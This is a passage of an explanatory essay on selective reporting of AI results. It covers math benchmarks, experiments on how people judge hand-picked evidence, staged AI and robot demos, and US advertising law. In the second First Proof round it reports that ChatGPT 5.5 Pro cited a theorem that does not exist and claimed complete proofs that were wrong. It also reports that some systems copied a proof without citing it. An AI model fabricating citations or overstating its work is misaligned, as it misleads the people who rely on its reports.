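Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős so that the list of problems would be fixed before any model started work, and successes could be counted against the full list. (It is separate from the original FrontierMath benchmark, which OpenAI secretly funded.) Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 that were open in August 2026. He picked those he thought most interesting and difficult, on the condition that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

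Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean, and a model must prove either that statement or its negation. A checking program accepts a proof only if it proves one of these two statements exactly as written and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, so no referee has to decide whether an argument is convincing. In the standard test, a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human guidance or internet access. No model could have memorized a complete solution, because none was known, although a new proof may still consist largely of known ideas.

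Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a resolution costs about $10,000 on average.

Astra resolved a third conjecture in the same run, but the researchers did not count it because the attempt cost $405, more than the $300 limit they had set beforehand. The attempt ran over the limit because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers had metered its spending at the prices of a cheaper model. A company that chose its limit after seeing the results could have reported three successes.

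The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported these separately. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
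| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra never resolved the other 63. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, with two to five attempts at each. Retrying helped with only a few of the conjectures, as it had with only some of the coding agents' tasks.

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. Problem 1 dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest of Erdős's problems still open. An announcement that Astra had disproved it for $405 would have been accurate and excellent publicity, but it would have left out almost all of the spending and every failure.

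The 3% score is most useful for comparing models, since all of them were given the same list under nearly the same conditions. It is not the rate at which Astra would solve open problems in general, because Bloom deliberately chose hard ones, which had remained open while many people were trying to solve the Erdős problems with AI. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard results that Lean's library doesn't contain.

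### First Proof: the first round

Another way to set the number of problems in advance is to use ones that mathematicians have solved but not published. The organizers then know that every problem has a solution and roughly how hard it is. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten such problems from their own research in *First Proof* (2026). Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The organizers posted their answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later, so that neither AI systems nor their users could look them up before then.

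Before posting the problems, the organizers tried many of them on GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They gave each system one attempt per problem and no coaching, although they expected coaching to produce better answers. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that AI produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. A web archive also contained a sketch of a proof for problem 1, but the models could not fill in its gaps.

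The organizers invited anyone to try the problems and asked for complete transcripts, but they did not enforce rules or grade the answers. Some submissions seemed to come from weeklong conversations between AI systems and people.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten problems and posted its attempts on February 14. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five attempts, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct. It had initially thought the same of its attempt at problem 2, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

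OpenAI was fairly open about how it produced these proofs. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems they presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". The company acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

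Retrying alone could produce the gap between OpenAI's five likely successes and the organizers' two, so the gap does not show that the new model was more than twice as good. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving any of the ten problems in one attempt. With one attempt at each problem, it will solve two on average. With three attempts at each, it will solve about five (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 49%), provided that someone can recognize the correct proofs.

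OpenAI researcher James Lee gave a different explanation. He said the model became more capable as its training continued. It solved problems 9 and 10 at first and at least three more later. His explanation may well be right, but the later versions also benefited from what staff had learned from earlier attempts, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects. People also could not always tell which proofs were correct, as the mistake over problem 2 shows, so choosing among attempts would have been less effective than in the example.

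### The second round

The organizers ran every test in the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which lasted from March to June 2026.

The organizers first collected unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Each contributor preregistered a statement about the problem's difficulty and the novelty of its proof, and promised not to work for an AI company until the end of September. The organizers then tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and dropped two whose answers followed quickly from published work. None of those models solved any of the ten problems the organizers chose. The scores therefore apply to problems that some good models had already failed to solve, and AI would probably do better on a random sample of research questions.

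Only systems that used publicly available models could enter. Each system had to answer all ten problems within 24 hours, in one attempt and without human help, and its developers had to let the organizers publish its code, answers and logs. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), published in China, reported that the requirement for public models excluded Aletheia, a system that Google had built for mathematics. This is a drawback of the rules, because companies' most capable systems are often unreleased.

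The organizers tested four systems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a short prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to develop and check an answer. Thirty expert referees graded the results, with two or three assigned to each solution. The organizers gave the systems animal names so that the referees wouldn't know which system had written each solution. A solution passed if the editors, after reading the referees' reports, rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

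| System | Developer | Solutions that passed, out of 10 problems | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Team led from ETH Zurich | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one of the four systems. That figure is itself a best-of-n result, and no single system achieved it. Ten problems are also too few to rank systems that scored five and six. Even if the ten were a random sample, a score of six would be compatible with a true success rate from about 31% to 83%.

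Technical faults affected two of the systems. Timeouts corrupted several of Momus's calls to the model, so its score may be too low. ProofCouncil never answered problem 6, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved the problem, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. This may be why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, put the best system's score at "six or seven".

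The organizers published the failures along with the successes. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Some of the rejected solutions looked like complete proofs. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known result at the crucial step, an error the organizers thought a non-expert would have trouble finding. A company that assessed its own results without expert referees might easily have counted both as successes.

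The referees also found that three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published for a related problem. Two of them did not cite his paper, although they copied its notation, including the labels in the argument. These solutions were still correct. Schwartz had expected that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone without it might work on the problem for years. Readers who saw only a list of solved problems would not have known that these solutions adapted an existing proof.

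First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI and disclosed them in the report on the results. It used the money for costs such as research funding for referees, not to pay its editors or directors.

### The third round

The organizers repeated the test in October 2026 with ten new problems and five systems, and First Proof (2026) announced the results in a press release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none. In this round wrong answers lost points, so a system with no proof could score higher by leaving the problem blank.

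According to the press release, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous round. That implies it solved seven in that round, but only six of its solutions had passed. The organizers appear to have credited it with the problem it couldn't answer because of the server errors. Because they had published the full results, readers can spot the discrepancy and decide which figure to use.

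Some of the improvement may be due to the problems, which differed between the two rounds. But ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had needed $117 to solve five, so the fall in cost is large either way. In both rounds, ProofCouncil solved more problems than a single query to OpenAI's model, but cost many times as much. A claim about what AI can do in mathematics is therefore incomplete unless it states the budget.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

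The largest set of results came from OpenAI's own tests. The company announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* on September 21, 2026 that a new internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The advisory group, known as AGMAI and based at the Institute for Advanced Study, asked mathematicians how companies should release such results and received more than 600 replies. Its survey described a case in which OpenAI had announced that many results existed without giving details. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI recommended ways to release results, but also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

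On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised statistics on the problems it had attempted and put their number at about 4,000, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports. The papers therefore cover about 9% of the problems it attempted.

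Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the 372 results. OpenAI classified 63% of them as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted, and another 27% as solutions to special cases. OpenAI supplied a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. By October 10 it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. They call the success rate "insanely impressive", and they are right, since many of these problems had resisted mathematicians for decades. They also note that it is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates are comparable only if the problems were equally hard, because a company can raise its success rate by attempting easier ones.

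Cost estimates should also count failed attempts. OpenAI estimated that the average result it published used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computing as a successful one, OpenAI spent the equivalent of about 32 hours, or $1,100 to $11,000, for every problem on which it had something to publish.

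*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would mean far less human guidance than Alpöge gave Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. However, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders have to take the company's word for how much its staff contributed.

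## How viewers and officials judge evidence that was chosen for them

A company that shows its successes and keeps quiet about its failures gains only if its audience doesn't allow for what is missing. In experiments, people become suspicious of silence and of hand-picked evidence, but usually not suspicious enough. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their products than buyers do. People in the experiments are usually less suspicious than they would be under one influential theory, in which buyers assume the worst of a silent seller and sellers therefore reveal everything.

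### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose four companies sell coding agents that succeed on 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of customers' tasks. Each company knows its own agent's rate and can either publish it with proof or say nothing. Buyers know the four rates but not which company has which, and they pay more for an agent they expect to be better.

If all four companies stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50%, from each. The companies at 80% and 60% can do better than that by publishing. Once they have, buyers expect only 30% from the two that are still silent, so the company at 40% publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the one company still silent is at 20%.

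| Still silent | What buyers expect of a silent company | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 50% | The companies at 80% and 60% |
| The companies at 40% and 20% | 30% | The company at 40% |
| The company at 20% | 20% | Nobody |

Economists call this process unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It implies that officials need not force companies to disclose anything, provided that disclosure is cheap and the law punishes lies. But it depends on several assumptions:

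- Companies can prove what they publish. A two-minute video can't prove a success rate.
- Buyers know that a silent company has the information. In fact, as Agarwal and Jain noted about missing benchmark scores, the developer may never have run the test. It may even have avoided the test so that nobody could ask for the result.
- Companies have no other reason to keep quiet. A company with a good result might withhold it because publishing once would make a later silence harder to explain.
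- Buyers work out why a company would stay silent, and companies expect them to.

Real markets often don't unravel. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether buyers' reasoning was partly to blame. In a 2018 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues point out that many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and that many universities publicized only the rankings in which they did well. They also cite research on film studios, which tend to withhold their weaker movies from critics before release, a practice moviegoers don't fully allow for. Any of the four assumptions could fail in a real market, so the researchers built a game in which only the last one could fail.

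### A test with silent senders

The 324 participants played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more for closer guesses and senders earned more when receivers guessed high, so a sender was like a company that wants its product to look good. If the unraveling argument were right, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

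Some players learned the secret number after every round, while others received no feedback. Senders reported high numbers nearly always, but often hid a 2:

| Secret number | Reported, without feedback | Reported, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 85% |
| 4 | 94% | 96% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% |

Receivers were only partly skeptical when senders stayed silent. If they had drawn no conclusion from the silence, they would have guessed 3, the average of all the numbers. Without feedback, they guessed about 2.3 on average, but the hidden numbers averaged only about 1.8. A sender with a 2 therefore did better by hiding it, and on average, senders correctly predicted receivers' guesses. In most sessions people switched between the two roles, so they were too trusting as receivers even though they had anticipated this credulity in others as senders.

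Feedback reduced the average overestimate from about 0.5 to 0.2 over the whole game. By the last 15 rounds, the overestimate had almost disappeared, with receivers guessing 1.50 when the true average was 1.46. Raising the stakes tenfold left receivers' percentage losses about the same. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some players how often senders had reported each number, but these players' guesses in the next five rounds were no better. Players seem to have needed to discover their own mistakes many times before they improved.

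A programmer who uses a coding agent every day will soon notice if its launch video made the agent look better than it is, but a legislator who watches the same video before a vote may never find out.

### Evidence that leaves no gap

The receivers in that game could see that the sender had said nothing, but viewers of a launch video see a success and no sign that failures were left out.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how people judge evidence that was selected for them. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only if needed to show at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to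 answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one task the first number was 150, so nearly everyone would guess "above 100". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110 and withheld two numbers. Both had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the four visible numbers would say 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the median answer was 110, so people could do the arithmetic when they were shown values for the missing numbers.

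The median of 120 suggests that people correct halfway, but few individuals did so consistently. Enke estimated each participant's usual method across tasks. About half the participants were consistent enough to classify with some confidence, and 87% of those corrected either fully or not at all. A company's audience may likewise include some viewers who properly discount a hand-picked video and others who take it as typical.

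Enke ran further versions of the experiment to find out why so many people ignored the missing numbers. In one, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct and participants only had to remember that the hidden numbers existed. Many still averaged just the visible ones. In another, every missing number was certain to be a 70, and participants neglected the missing numbers more when the arithmetic for the visible ones was hard than when it was easy. Apparently, the hidden numbers often didn't come to mind at all, especially when people were busy with what they could see. A viewer working to follow a technical demonstration is probably busy in the same way.

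A short on-screen reminder about the numbers participants did not see cut the neglect roughly in half. Feedback, which had helped Jin and colleagues' receivers, made no difference here, perhaps because Enke's participants had done only six tasks with feedback before the ones he compared. They also learned only the true average and what they would have earned, so they could see that they were wrong but not why.

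People make similar mistakes when they learn from one another's results. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where players could see how others' investments had turned out. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because skilled investors avoid more of the bad projects, so the results others see look better.

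### When people know it is the best of fifty

Telling viewers how many attempts there were should remove much of the problem. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The balls in each urn were marked A, B, C or D, and 45% of those in the red urn were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the receiver. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more the higher this answer was, and receivers did best by stating their true beliefs.

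If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the urn is red with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the sender has fifty balls and shows the best, an A is very weak evidence, because a red urn is practically certain to yield at least one A in fifty draws and a yellow urn will do so 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). The receiver should still put the probability of red at about 50%, much as the viewer of a video chosen from fifty attempts should hardly change their mind.

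Receivers knew how many balls the sender had. When they saw a single A, they answered 82% on average if the sender had one ball and 64% if the sender had fifty. Part of the remaining confidence was reasonable, because some senders with a yellow urn declined to show their best ball, which made an A more informative. After allowing for how senders behaved, Farina and colleagues estimate that receivers still discounted the evidence too little, lowering their answers by 17 points when they should have lowered them by 26. When senders could show three of their fifty balls, the figures were 28 and 43.

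The senders who held back showed their best balls when the urn was red but not when it was yellow, although the rules allowed it and it would not have been a lie. They made up 9% of senders in the version of the game where senders picked three balls from ten, and 17% in the version where they picked three from fifty. They earned 32 points a round in the first version, against 60 for senders who always showed their best balls, and 51 against 65 in the second. A company that publishes only representative results may face a similar disadvantage when its rivals don't.

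### When chosen evidence is better than random evidence

An audience that knows the selection rule can sometimes learn more from chosen evidence than from the same amount of random evidence. In the urn game, the correlation between the urn's color and an ideal receiver's answer was 0.82 when senders chose three balls from ten, and 0.73 when they had only three balls to show. Ten draws from a yellow urn contain only one A on average, so its sender usually had to show some weaker balls. Fifty draws contain five on average, which is enough to imitate a red urn, and the correlation fell to 0.39 when senders chose from fifty.

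*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows when selection helps a decision maker and when it hurts. A 2018 draft by Di Tillio and colleagues starts with the simplest case, in which a score is the sum of a system's true quality and a random error. If F(ε) is the probability that the error is at most ε, then the error in the highest of n scores has the distribution F(ε)<sup>n</sup>. If the audience knows n, a larger n makes the highest score more informative when log(−log F) is concave and less informative when it is convex.

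Normally distributed errors meet the first condition. Suppose a company reports the highest of ten runs of a test with a standard error of 2 points. A viewer who knows this can subtract the expected excess of about 3 points. The error that remains has a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw does. One score that the viewer knows to be the best of ten is therefore better evidence than one score from a random run. (The average of all ten would be better still, with an error of about 0.6 points.)

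Exponentially distributed errors, which occasionally produce an extremely high result, have the opposite effect. The highest of ten draws varies about 24% more than a single draw, so selection leaves the viewer worse informed even after the correction.

Between these two cases is the Gumbel distribution, where F(ε) = exp(−e<sup>−ε</sup>). The highest of n errors then has the distribution

F(ε)<sup>n</sup> = exp(−n e<sup>−ε</sup>) = F(ε − log n)

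This is the original curve moved up by log n. A viewer who knows n can subtract log n and learn exactly as much as from a single random score. The company has paid for n attempts and gained nothing, so it would have been better off if it could have promised to make only one.

These favorable results apply to scores that can keep rising. Most launch videos show a task that the agent either completes or fails. Once a poor agent has had enough attempts to succeed, its best result looks the same as a good agent's. The urn game has the same limit, since no ball is better than an A.

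They also depend on knowing n. Suppose a viewer sees a score with a normal error of 2 points and thinks it equally likely that the company ran the test once or reported the best of fifty runs. The viewer should subtract nothing in the first case and about 4.5 points in the second. Subtracting half of that leaves a typical error of about 2.7 points, compared with 2 points for a single random run. In the Gumbel case, the viewer also can't subtract log n without knowing n. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about n tends to harm the decision maker, although a chosen result can sometimes still be more useful than a random one.

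### Decisions to approve or refuse

Officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions based on evidence, such as whether an agency should let an AI system process benefit claims. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested a similar decision in the laboratory, based on an earlier and simpler model by Di Tillio and colleagues. The test covers selection from two possible results, not from a large number.

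A project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin was all red or all blue with equal probability, and each red ball was worth one point. The presenter, who earned money only if the evaluator accepted the project, picked one bin to reveal. To accept, the evaluator had to give up a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. In the first half of the experiment, presenters picked a bin blindly. In the second half, they could secretly look into one bin first, and 84% of the time they revealed that bin if it was red and the other one if it was blue, which made a red result most likely.

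An evaluator should interpret both colors differently if the presenter has secretly looked in the bins before choosing one to reveal. After a blind pick, a red bin means the project is worth 75 points on average, and a blue bin means it is worth 25. If the presenter looked first, a red bin means an average of only 67 points, and a blue bin means zero, because the presenter would reveal a blue bin only if both were blue.

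An evaluator with 70 points at stake should therefore accept a red result after a blind pick and refuse it after a secret look, but acceptance fell only from 51% to 46%. With 10 points at stake, evaluators should have stopped accepting blue results altogether, but acceptance fell only from 60% to 43%. This part of the experiment had just 18 evaluators, and neither change was statistically significant. Another 18 evaluators faced a computer program that always used the selective strategy, and they adjusted more. Their acceptance fell from 65% to 46% for the red result and from 88% to 37% for the blue one. Degan and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about what a human presenter would do may explain part of the difference.

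Presenters gained from the secret look when evaluators had 40 or 70 points at stake, and never lost from it. Evaluators as a group did slightly better with 10 or 40 points at stake, because a bad result was now more informative, but slightly worse with 70. If this carries over to AI demonstrations, selection most harms officials who have good reason to demand strong evidence, such as those deciding about a system whose mistakes would be serious.

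How far the results of these experiments apply to officials is uncertain. The participants were volunteers judging numbers and colored balls, while officials have staff, expertise and the chance to ask questions. But officials seldom get the quick, repeated feedback that corrected the receivers' judgments in Jin and colleagues' game.

Farina and colleagues' results suggest that a law requiring every AI company to publish a demonstration or benchmark score would achieve little if the company could choose which one. When senders had ten or fifty balls to choose from, they already filled between 95% and 100% of the places available to them, because they had plenty of good balls to show. Farina and colleagues also doubt that a direct ban on selection would work, because outsiders would have difficulty detecting violations.

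## Staged and edited demonstrations, and the advertising law on them

Staging can mislead even viewers who know that a company made only one attempt. In well-documented cases, companies have hidden the real inputs and timing, earlier failures, editing and human operators. US advertising law addresses some of these practices more directly than it addresses choosing which attempts to show, because the Supreme Court decided in 1965 that a fake demonstration can be illegal even if the product works.

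### Timing and input: Google's Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini model on December 6, 2023 with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws a duck, makes hand gestures and shuffles cups while talking to Gemini, which seems to watch and answer in real time. The video had a million views within about a day.

TechCrunch compared the video with a blog post by Google explaining how the company made it. Google's staff had filmed the scenes first, then given Gemini still frames from the footage, along with typed prompts. They dubbed in the spoken questions afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

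| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | A person silently makes gestures, and Gemini recognizes rock, paper, scissors | Showed all three gestures at once and typed "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: It's a game." |
| Planets | A person asks whether three drawings are in the correct order | Also told Gemini to consider the distance from the sun and explain its reasoning |
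| Cups | Gemini follows a hidden ball without instructions | Explained the game and taught Gemini how to play it |

Gemini does appear to have produced the answers. But the video implied that Gemini could follow live speech and moving images, and its answers to typed prompts and still frames did not show that.

Google disclosed part of this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, text at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout". A notice in the description, below the "more" button, added that Google had reduced the delay before each answer and shortened Gemini's outputs. Neither notice mentioned still images or typed prompts. Google disclosed those only in the linked blog post, and most viewers heard about them after Bloomberg's Parmy Olson reported the discrepancy.

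Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real" and said that Google had only shortened parts of it (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, said that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". A video can be both a record of what a model did and an illustration of what future products might do only if it shows viewers which parts are which. Hsiao also said that all the prompts were real, but the question about the planets that viewers heard was not the full prompt that Gemini received. Vinyals later showed a run in which Gemini ordered the planets without the hint about the sun, although the prompt still described it as an expert on planets.

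### Fixed routes and retakes: Tesla's driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. In a caption, Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself."

Testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how his team made the video. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2023), the car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in 3D. Drivers took control during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the team wanted to show what it could build into the system, not what customers could get in 2016.

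Even if nobody touched the controls in the final take, the video showed only that the car could complete a route Tesla had prepared. The New York Times reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. No Tesla employee confirmed how the company made the video until Elluswamy testified, and Reuters published his account more than six years after the video's release.

### Post-production: a film made with Sora

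In early 2024 OpenAI gave a few production teams access to Sora, its text-to-video model. The Toronto company Shy Kids used it to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head. According to Futurism, OpenAI presented the film without saying that it had needed extra editing.

Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, described the work in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). The balloon changed color from one clip to the next and sometimes had a face on it, so the team recolored it and removed the faces. Many clips came out in slow motion and needed speeding up. The team could not get Sora to tilt the camera from the man's jeans up to his balloon, so they generated a tall image and created the movement by cropping it. They also stabilized and color-corrected much of the footage and increased the resolution of all of it.

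Cederberg guessed that the team generated about 300 times as much footage as it used in *Air Head*. For a film of a minute and a half, that would require at least 1,350 clips of 10 to 20 seconds each. He also spoke of "hundreds" of clips of that length, which suggests a somewhat lower ratio. By either estimate, the team used only a small fraction of its footage, and it also edited the film heavily.

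The film is good evidence of what a skilled team could do with Sora. Three people finished it in about two weeks, and filmmakers always discard footage. But a user who typed in a prompt would have got a raw clip, and the editing removed the faults that user would have noticed first.

### Hidden human control: humanoid robots

At a Tesla event in Burbank, California, in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, cites people familiar with the event who said employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions. They could walk without help. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software.

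Musk did not mention the remote operators in his webcast remarks, but some guests found out at the event. In one video, a robot tending bar says that it is being "assisted by a human". Others did not realize that people were operating the robots remotely. Gene Munster, who runs an investment firm, wrote that he had been "fooled", and another investor told clients that Optimus "stole the show".

After such an event, viewers have reason to doubt later demonstrations too. In December 2025, an Optimus robot handing out water bottles in Miami raised both hands to its head and fell backward. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that some viewers of the footage thought a remote operator had been taking off a headset, though nobody has confirmed this. Two months earlier, Musk had said that nobody was controlling an Optimus robot that performed kung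 fu at a film premiere, but viewers could not check that either.

Some robot makers now tell viewers who is controlling the robot. In October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter tested NEO, a household robot from 1X, while a person in another room operated it. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X's video labeled the two scenes in which the robot worked alone. 1X said the label was accurate, but viewers had to infer that a person was operating the robot in the other scenes.

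Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers on October 28, 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and one had partial labels. Five had no statement, and the site could not check the last one. Ten videos are too few to describe the whole industry, and the labels are only the makers' own claims. Still, the unlabeled videos included Unitree's launch video for the H2-X, and the post of it on X had 14.7 million impressions.

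In that launch video, the H2-X kicks in a car door and does a flip after jumping from a platform about 4 meters high. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg the next day at a conference in Hangzhou. The fall suggests only that the robot doesn't land every flip, not that Unitree faked the video.

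In June 2026, Qualia posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes, with a caption saying that the company made robots work "on the floor, not in a demo". Qualia, which Google DeepMind had accepted into a partner program, makes robotics software and doesn't build robots. When a viewer asked about the robot, founder Fabian Kerj replied that it was "not a real robot", according to Tangermann in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot*.

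Google labeled its robot video more carefully in July 2026. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* quotes Google's promise of "real-time footage" of "fully autonomous" robots. These labels address the faults of the 2023 video but don't give the number of takes. Google had also trained the model specifically on every task shown, so the video is little evidence about other tasks. In September 2026, Figure published a success rate for its robot of 56% of attempts across thirty homes it had never been in. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

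### A fake demonstration of a true claim

The main legal precedent concerns three television commercials that Colgate-Palmolive and its advertising agency made for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. In each, an announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturizing power, and someone put it on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved the surface clean. The "sandpaper" was plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could soften real sandpaper of that kind, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. Real sandpaper would also have looked like plain colored paper on the televisions of the time.

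The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found two deceptions, one about the soaking time and one about the plexiglass. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the companies were contesting only the plexiglass finding. An appeals court had agreed with them that a commercial deceives nobody if it accurately portrays what the product can do.

The Supreme Court disagreed. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed for the sake of argument that Rapid Shave worked as shown and that Colgate had confirmed this in an experiment. But the commercials also told viewers that they were seeing the experiment for themselves, which was false.

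The companies argued that buyers care only about whether the product works. Warren replied that the law also protects buyers' other reasons for choosing it. A seller may not invent a higher original price, pass off reprocessed goods as new or make up a testimonial, even if the product is good. A fake test is like a fake testimonial because the seller claims to offer evidence beyond its own word but doesn't provide it. Warren thought it didn't matter whether viewers relied on a celebrity, a testing agency or their own eyes.

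The companies also complained that some products can't be demonstrated on television without props. Warren answered that in such cases the seller should disclose the simulation or do without the commercial.

The ruling allows some props. In Warren's example, actors in a commercial enjoy "ice cream" that is really mashed potato. The advertiser need not disclose the substitution, because the potato isn't used to prove anything. But if the commercial invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves, the potato is being used as false proof of that texture.

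### Dubbed and speeded-up AI videos

Under this reasoning, Google could not have defended the Gemini video just by showing that the model could do the same things live. The video was titled "Hands-on", and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was to see them in action. Both encouraged viewers to treat the video as direct evidence, although dubbed questions had replaced the typed hints. A regulator would still have to show that the substitution was material, meaning likely to affect people's decisions. That seems likely for a developer deciding whether to build a voice assistant on Gemini. Google's best defense would be that it linked to its blog post, but the link was below a "more" button, where viewers could easily miss it.

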